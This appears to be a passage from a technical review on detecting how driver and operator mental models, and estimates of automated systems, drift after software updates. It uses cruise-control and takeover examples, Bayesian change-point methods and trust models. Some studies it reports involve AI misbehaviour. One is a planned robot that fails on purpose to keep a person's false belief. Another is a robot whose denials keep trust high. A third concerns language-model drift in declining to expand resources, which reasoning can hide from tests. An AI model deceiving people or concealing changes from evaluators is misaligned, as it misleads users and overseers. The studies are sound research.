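Aᶜ(*h*) ⊆ Aᶜ(*s*) and Aᵒ(*s*) ⊆ Aᵒ(*h*)

As before, Aᶜ is the set of possible commands and Aᵒ is the set of possible observations. The operator need not know every command, but the commands they know must work, and they must expect any observation that can occur. For example, someone who never makes calls from a desk phone still needs to know that it may ring.

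Maudoux and colleagues build the units with an algorithm that first cuts the full model into simple paths and loops. It then adds to each piece every observation that can occur along it, and any further observations that can follow.

Their example is a simplified nuclear reactor, whose full model splits into seven pieces. From one piece, the operator learns to start and stop the reactor. The algorithm adds the high- and low-pressure warnings to this piece because they can occur whenever the reactor is running. An operator who knows only this piece would not be surprised by a warning, but would have to consult the manual or a colleague about what to do next.

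To represent learning, Maudoux and colleagues combine two models by starting from their initial states and merging any states that the same events lead to. They prove that an operator can learn the units in any order and stop after any of them without risking a surprise, and learning them all gives the operator full control.

This suggests that retraining should teach drivers about new observations before they next use the machine, whereas new commands can wait. In the cruise control example, the automatic restart belongs in every unit that includes a stop. If version 2 also had a new button for choosing the distance to the vehicle ahead, drivers could learn about it later.

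Merging adds knowledge but never removes any, which is a drawback after an update. In the model of version 1, the car is in the same state before and after three seconds have passed. Merging this model with a correct model of version 2 therefore joins the short stop and the long stop into one state, in which the car may either follow or stay. The driver again has full control but does not know the three-second rule. If the update had removed a command, the merged model would still contain it, and the driver might try to use it. A retraining course therefore has to teach drivers which old rule no longer applies.

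Maudoux and colleagues leave a comparison with real training material to future work. They also assume that operators do not use the system while they are learning a unit. An airline can meet this assumption by keeping pilots on the ground until they finish a course, but a carmaker that updates cars overnight would have to postpone the new feature until the driver had completed the training.

### Learning a model of the driver

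Automata learning can also produce the operator model, if the analyst has something that answers like an operator. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, use a simulated driver built in ACT-R. This is a cognitive architecture, a general program for simulating how people perceive, remember and decide. The driver follows another car on a single-lane road and changes acceleration according to the formula

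Δ*a* = *k*₁ Δ*thw* + *k*₂ (*thw* − *thw*_follow) Δ*t*

Here *thw* is the time headway, the gap to the car ahead divided by the driver's speed, and *thw*_follow is the headway the driver wants. The constant *k*₁ determines how strongly the driver reacts to a changing headway, and *k*₂ determines how strongly the driver corrects a difference between *thw* and *thw*_follow.

Hajnorouzi and colleagues divided the headway into four levels and used these as inputs for L*. Each answer consisted of the driver's chosen acceleration and the mental steps that led to it, such as "attend, read, encode, retrieve, decide". L* produced a state machine with 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each headway level in each state.

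They then used the tool UPPAAL to find a safe strategy for the automation. UPPAAL treats the problem as a game in which the automation must keep the car behind the one in front until it reaches its destination, however the modelled driver and traffic behave and whichever modelled sensor errors occur. It found a strategy with three modes. The automation leaves the driver alone when the risk is low, gives a hint when the risk rises and brakes when the risk becomes critical.

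The guarantee holds for the 13-state driver, a simplification of the ACT-R driver, so the analyst next runs the strategy with the full ACT-R simulation. If a run breaks a safety requirement, the analyst uses it as a counterexample to relearn the driver model and computes a new strategy. If no safe strategy exists, the analyst refines the driver model or gives the automation more possible actions.

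In their case study, Hajnorouzi and colleagues learned the driver model and found a strategy. They had not yet applied the refinement loop, and they do not guarantee that it would ever settle. In the published fragment of a simulation, the car twice accelerates at a different rate from the one the driver chose, even though it is in the mode that should not interfere with the driver. The log may record the two values at different moments, which would explain the mismatch.

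No real driver took part, and the researchers say tests with people are still necessary. They also suggest that the automation should keep comparing its predictions with what the driver does. Mismatches could reveal that the driver model is out of date, although the automation would still have to distinguish a lasting change from an unusual day.

Another approach is to translate a simulated person's rules directly into a state machine. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues, 2026) uses a framework that describes what ACT-R has in common with similar architectures such as Soar. The researchers translated three small tasks by hand into the language of nuXmv, a program that checks state machines. In one task, a simulated person may be hungry, thirsty or both, and eats before drinking. The other two involve remembering who was where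 and measuring out water with two jugs.

Ganeriwala and colleagues did not run the automatic checks, so their work shows only that such a translation is possible. They also left out Soar's way of learning new rules and the randomness in ACT-R's memory, both of which an analyst would need to find out how a mental model drifts. They plan to build a compiler to automate the translation and to add learning later.

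### Why people are harder to query

L* starts every query from the same state. A tester can reset a cruise control between queries but can't make a driver forget the previous question. The question "Does the car restart by itself after a short stop?" may even give the driver the idea that it does. After the 43 sequences in the small example, the driver might have a different mental model from the one the analyst set out to describe.

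People also answer inconsistently. If a test car responds in two different ways to the same sequence, the analyst can repeat the sequence until the reason is clear. Repetition is less useful with a driver, who may have guessed, misread the question or learned something between answers, because each repeat is another chance to learn. The driver also can't answer an equivalence query, because people are often unaware of the gaps in their knowledge.

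An analyst who has models of both versions can ask far fewer questions, because only the differences between the versions matter. The two training items in the cruise control example can also serve as a test if drivers answer them before any explanation.

| Vehicle ahead leaves after two seconds | Vehicle ahead leaves after ten seconds | Likely mental model |
|---|---|---|
| "My car stays" | "My car stays" | Version 1 |
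| "My car follows" | "My car stays" | Version 2 |
| "My car follows" | "My car follows" | Version 2 without the three-second condition |

The analyst could ask each question to a different group of drivers, so that one question doesn't influence the answer to the other. This would show how common each answer is, but not which mental model a particular driver has. Watching drivers in a simulator would give better evidence of what they would do on the road, but they would also learn how the car behaves as they drove.

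A short test like this can miss misconceptions unrelated to the update. It also doesn't measure how often drivers meet each kind of stop, which can change even when the rules stay the same.

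## Updating probabilities when old data no longer apply

An update can change how often each of a machine's transitions happens without changing the states or transitions themselves. To represent this, the analyst gives each transition a probability that depends only on the current state, which turns the state machine into a *Markov chain*.

Take a car that drives itself in stretches. After each stretch, the trip ends with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 the car asks the driver to take over. The driver does so correctly with probability *p*, deals with the problem and hands control back, so a new stretch begins. Otherwise the car makes an emergency stop, which ends the trip. If *r* is the chance that a trip ends in an emergency stop, then

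*r* = 0.1[(1 − *p*) + *pr*], so *r* = 0.1(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − 0.1*p*)

The only unknown here is *p*, but real models have many more. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) describes a Markov model of a driver who may be attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and a controller that tries to restore attention with alerts and changes of speed. The controller's reaction time is easy to measure, but the rates at which the driver's attention rises and falls, for every combination of alerts and speed, have to come from data on drivers. Those data would go out of date if drivers got used to the alerts.

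### Three estimates from one record

Suppose the driver took over correctly on 90 of 100 occasions before a software update and on 3 of 10 after it. The update did not change the rules for handing over control. The estimate of *p*, the probability that the driver takes over correctly, depends on how much weight the old record gets.

| Weight of the old record | Estimate of *p* | Trips ending in an emergency stop | Limit of 5% | Limit of 2% |
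|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | (90 + 3) ÷ (100 + 10) = 0.85 | 1.7% | Met | Met |
| One tenth | (9 + 3) ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.60 | 4.3% | Met | Broken |
| None | 3 ÷ 10 = 0.30 | 7.2% | Broken | Broken |

If the driver still had a 90% chance of success at each takeover, only about one in 110,000 sets of ten takeovers would have three or fewer successes. So *p* has almost certainly fallen, and the first row is wrong. But ten takeovers are too few to estimate the new value precisely. A standard 95% interval for 3 successes out of 10 runs from 0.07 to 0.65, which includes the estimate in the second row.

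### Slow updating and fast forgetting

Bayesian updating combines a prior estimate with new data. Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking*, use a form in which the prior consists of a best guess, *p*₀, and the number of imaginary observations that the guess is worth, *n*₀:

new estimate = (*n*₀*p*₀ + successes) ÷ (*n*₀ + attempts)

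With *p*₀ = 0.9, the formula gives the first row of the table when *n*₀ = 100 and the second when *n*₀ = 10. It works well while *p* stays the same but responds slowly after *p* changes. If the driver keeps succeeding 30% of the time, the estimate that starts from *n*₀ = 100 will not cross the 5% limit until about 165 takeovers after the update, about 115 of them failures.

A *forgetting factor*, λ, speeds this up by shrinking the old record a little before adding each new case:

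*S*′ = λ*S* + *x*, *N*′ = λ*N* + 1, estimate = *S*′ ÷ *N*′

*S* is the weighted number of successes, *N* is the weighted number of attempts, and *x* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Over time, *N* approaches 1 ÷ (1 − λ), which is roughly how many recent cases the estimate is based on. The table shows what happens if *p* has long been 0.9 and then falls to 0.3.

| λ | Cases remembered | Average estimate ten takeovers after the fall | Typical random error before the fall |
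|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

The estimate that reacts fastest is also the noisiest. With λ = 0.8, a single failure lowers it from 0.90 to 0.72 and breaks the 2% limit, even though a driver with a 90% success rate fails one takeover in ten on average. Constant forgetting also discards rare events even when nothing has changed. A type of failure that occurs once in 1,000 takeovers has almost no weight left by the next time it happens, so the analyst's model loses it, much as pilots forget rules they rarely use.

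### Finding the moment of change

With *change-point detection*, the analyst keeps all the data until there is evidence of a change and then discards what came before it. For a record of *w* takeovers, the likelihood of a change after the first *x* is

L(*x*) = *a*^*N* (1 − *a*)^(*x* − *N*) × *b*^*M* (1 − *b*)^(*w* − *x* − *M*)

*N* is now the number of successes among the first *x* takeovers, and *M* is the number among the rest. The success rates before and after the change are *a* = *N*/*x* and *b* = *M*/(*w* − *x*). If there was a change, and all dates were equally likely before seeing the data, dividing L(*x*) by its sum over all values of *x* gives the probability of each change point.

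In the takeover example, L(100) is about 6,200 times the likelihood of a constant success rate of 0.85. Two adjustable rates always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst has to decide how large a ratio to treat as evidence of a change.

Zhao and colleagues run this calculation only when a check that takes less computation suggests that something has changed. They give *p*₀ and *n*₀ as ranges, so the estimate is also a range. It normally narrows as data accumulate, but it widens when the observed rate falls outside the prior range, and this triggers the full calculation. They tested the method on simulated sequences in which the true probability started at 0.3.

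| True change | Observation at which the method reacted | Estimated time of change |
|---|---|---|
| To 0.7 after observation 500 | 690 | 504 |
| To 0.5 after observation 500 | 976 | 492 |
| To 0.4 after observation 500 | Never | None |
| To 0.7 after observation 500, back to 0.3 after 600 | Never | None |
| To 0.7 after observation 100 | 131 | 93 |
| Gradually to 0.7 between observations 500 and 900 | 1,003 | 651 |

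The method dated sudden changes accurately once it detected them, but detection could take hundreds of observations. It detected the early change sooner because fewer old observations diluted the new ones. When the researchers kept only the latest 500 observations, the method also detected the small step, at observation 924. With narrower prior ranges, it detected the start of the brief change but not the recovery. They then applied both settings to a sequence in which nothing changed and got four false alarms. These did little harm, because the estimated range nearly always still contained the true value. A false alarm about a driver could matter more if the carmaker switched the feature off in response.

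Few drivers will ever make 190 takeovers after an update. A carmaker could combine the records of many drivers and react within days, but it would detect only changes that are common among those drivers.

Changes are also hard to detect in principle. According to *Robust Bayesian inference in complex models with possibility theory* (2022), when data arrive one at a time, only later observations can distinguish an outlier from a real change. A detector must also assume something about how long stable periods last, because otherwise the most likely result is a change at every observation. A published update date helps with both problems because the analyst can set *x* to that date and check only whether the rates before and after it differ, which isn't possible when updates are silent.

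### Checking a safety limit during use

Engineers can recalculate a safety figure whenever the estimates behind it change, a method called *runtime probabilistic model checking*. If the estimates are ranges, the result is a range too. In the takeover example, *p* is estimated to be between 0.07 and 0.65, so between 3.7% and 9.4% of trips end in an emergency stop. The limit of 5% lies inside this range, so the data do not yet show whether the car meets it, although the single figure of 7.2% would suggest that it does not.

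Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a simulated underwater vehicle whose active sensor must take at least 20 accurate measurements in every 10 metres. After 300 seconds, the sensor slowed from six measurements per second to two. The method detected the change at 358 seconds and estimated that it had happened at 299 seconds. Model checking then showed that the vehicle was violating the requirement, so the controller could change the sensor settings and send the vehicle back over the stretch it had measured badly. A carmaker could likewise re-examine the trips made between an update and the alarm.

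A safety limit often concerns an event that has never happened, such as a crash after a failed takeover. In *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024) therefore also count time without such an event as evidence about its rate. In their simulated mission, an underwater robot cleans the chains that anchor floating wind turbines. Before each attempt, it checks which plans keep the probability of catastrophic damage at or below 5% and leave enough energy. At the third chain, all eight plans passed before the first attempt, seven passed after that attempt failed, and five passed after the second failed. The third attempt succeeded.

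### Trust as a hidden state

The chance that an operator intervenes can also change after each success or failure, because the outcome affects the operator's trust. Some researchers model trust as a hidden state, which the machine cannot observe but can estimate from what the operator does. Wang and Pinto note that such states are hard to define and measure but have been useful in engineering models.

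Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied people clearing a table with a robot. For each object, the person could let the robot pick it up or step in. The model has three parts:

θ′ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean αθ + β

*b* = *S*(γθ + η)

P(person lets the robot continue) = *S*(*b* × reward for success + (1 − *b*) × reward for failure)

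Trust, θ, runs from 1 to 7, and α and β depend on what the robot has just done. The person's belief that the robot will succeed with this object is *b*. The function *S*(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people, and it predicted their choices slightly better than a model without trust.

The robot then used the model to plan. It moved three plastic bottles first and a wine glass last, whereas a robot that ignored trust began with the glass. People stepped in to save the glass 31% less often with the robot that accounted for trust in an online experiment with 201 participants, and 71% less often in a laboratory experiment with 20. Neither robot failed, so every intervention was unnecessary.

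Chen and colleagues also calculated a plan for a robot that would drop the glass 90% of the time. If the person seemed too trusting, the robot would fail with the bottles on purpose, so that the person would step in when it reached for the glass. In simulation, this plan scored better than one that maximised trust (−1.36 against −1.65). They did not test it on people.

After this experience, a person would do the right thing at the glass because of a false belief about the bottles. The plan makes sense only because the model represents trust as a single number. Someone with a more detailed mental model could rely on the robot for bottles but not for glasses, so a warning about the glass would be enough. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that several numbers might be more accurate. They also assume that the robot's abilities never change, so the model as it stands cannot represent an update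 that changes them.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as either high or low. In an online game, participants chose whether to let a robot deliver medicine on its own or steer it themselves. The robot failed a quarter of the time, and after each failure it gave one of four kinds of message. The researchers used the choices of 16 people, over 60 rounds each, to estimate how trust changed after a failure.

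| Robot's message | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

These estimates rest on little data. Each message would have followed only about 60 failures even if everyone had always sent the robot and the messages had been equally common. Sending the robot was also the worse choice for participants. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100, so sending it earned 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average, while steering it always earned 30. A denial that kept trust high therefore kept people making that choice. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials when the robot is at fault.

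*ToP-ToM* (2023) reports that in earlier work, a robot that plans to change people's trust can also become manipulative. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) describes a planner that instead aims to correct what the person and the robot believe about each other's intentions and abilities. The planner improved both trust and team performance.

### Which side has changed

As with the driver and the steering assistant, joint performance doesn't show which side has changed. A change on either side can cause the same fall from 90% to 30%, as this table shows by separating takeovers with early requests from those with late requests.

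| | Correct after an early request | Correct after a late request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 88 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 90 of 100 |
| After, if the car has changed | 1 of 1 | 2 of 9 | 3 of 10 |
| After, if the driver has changed | 3 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 3 of 10 |

In the second row, the driver handles each kind of takeover as well as before, but the car now usually requests them late. In the third row, the car requests takeovers early as often as before, but the driver has become worse at them, perhaps from watching the road less. New roads or bad weather could produce the same total even if neither the car nor the driver had changed.

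The analyst can test the new version of the car by giving it the sensor recordings from the 100 old takeovers and checking when it issues a takeover request. The driver plays no part in this test, so any difference comes from the car. But the recordings stop being realistic if the new version would have steered the car somewhere else.

For language models, replaying old cases means asking the same questions at different times, which can reveal changes that the version number does not show. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites two tests of ChatGPT-5 made two months apart under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests. But a model's answers vary even when the model has not changed, so the analyst has to know how large a difference chance can produce.

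Kaplan measured this on small open models, including Qwen3.5-9B. One set of 30 questions, each worded six ways, tested whether the model would decline to expand its own resources or influence beyond what its task needed. A second model classified the answers, and drift was the change in the percentage that declined. Each version answered every wording of every question twice. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a change must be larger than that to stand out from noise.

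Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers. The classifier contributed 2 to 16% of it, so adding questions would improve precision much more than using a better classifier would. The smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, which was about 3 points when Qwen reasoned before answering and 6.5 to 8 points when it did not. Halving that minimum would take four times as many questions.

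Kaplan trained copies of Qwen on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of harmful advice to create a known change. The table compares each copy with one trained only on correct advice, because any further training can alter a model.

| Share of harmful advice | Drift with reasoning on (percentage points) | Drift with reasoning off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
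| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The copy trained on 75% harmful advice had drifted by 30 points with reasoning off, but looked unchanged with reasoning on. In a separate run, about 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) cut its drift from 21 points to 5. Kaplan suggests that the training mainly changed the model's direct answers, because the examples contained no reasoning, or that reasoning restores the effect of earlier safety training. Reasoning also pushes all the copies close to 100%, which leaves little room for differences to show. This explains part of the effect, but it cannot account for a gap of 30 points.

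Kaplan's experiment shows that a replay can miss a large change if the analyst tries only one setting. For example, if a company tests a model with reasoning on and later shortens the reasoning to save money, its users get a version it hasn't tested. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately and did not test companies' own updates, so the experiment doesn't show how often reasoning hides a change in practice.

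The analyst can give the driver a prediction test. The driver watches recordings that stop a few seconds before each takeover request and says whether the car will issue one and how soon. As with the two cruise control questions, answers that match only the old version suggest that the driver has not updated their mental model. If the answers no longer match even the old version, although the driver or similar drivers used to predict it well, the mental model has drifted. A driver who predicts the new version correctly but still takes over badly has some other problem, such as inattention or too little time, and explaining the update again would not help.

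The answer also determines which old data still apply. Suppose the replay shows that the new version asks late in 90 of the 100 old cases, and the prediction test and a few simulated takeovers suggest that the driver is the same as before. The old success rates for each kind of request are then still valid, and only their proportions have changed:

*p* = 0.1 × 88/90 + 0.9 × 2/10 = 0.28

This estimate gives the old takeovers full weight and doesn't require any failed takeovers on the road after the update. It is weakest in its success rate for late requests, which is based on only ten cases, so the simulated takeovers should concentrate on late requests.
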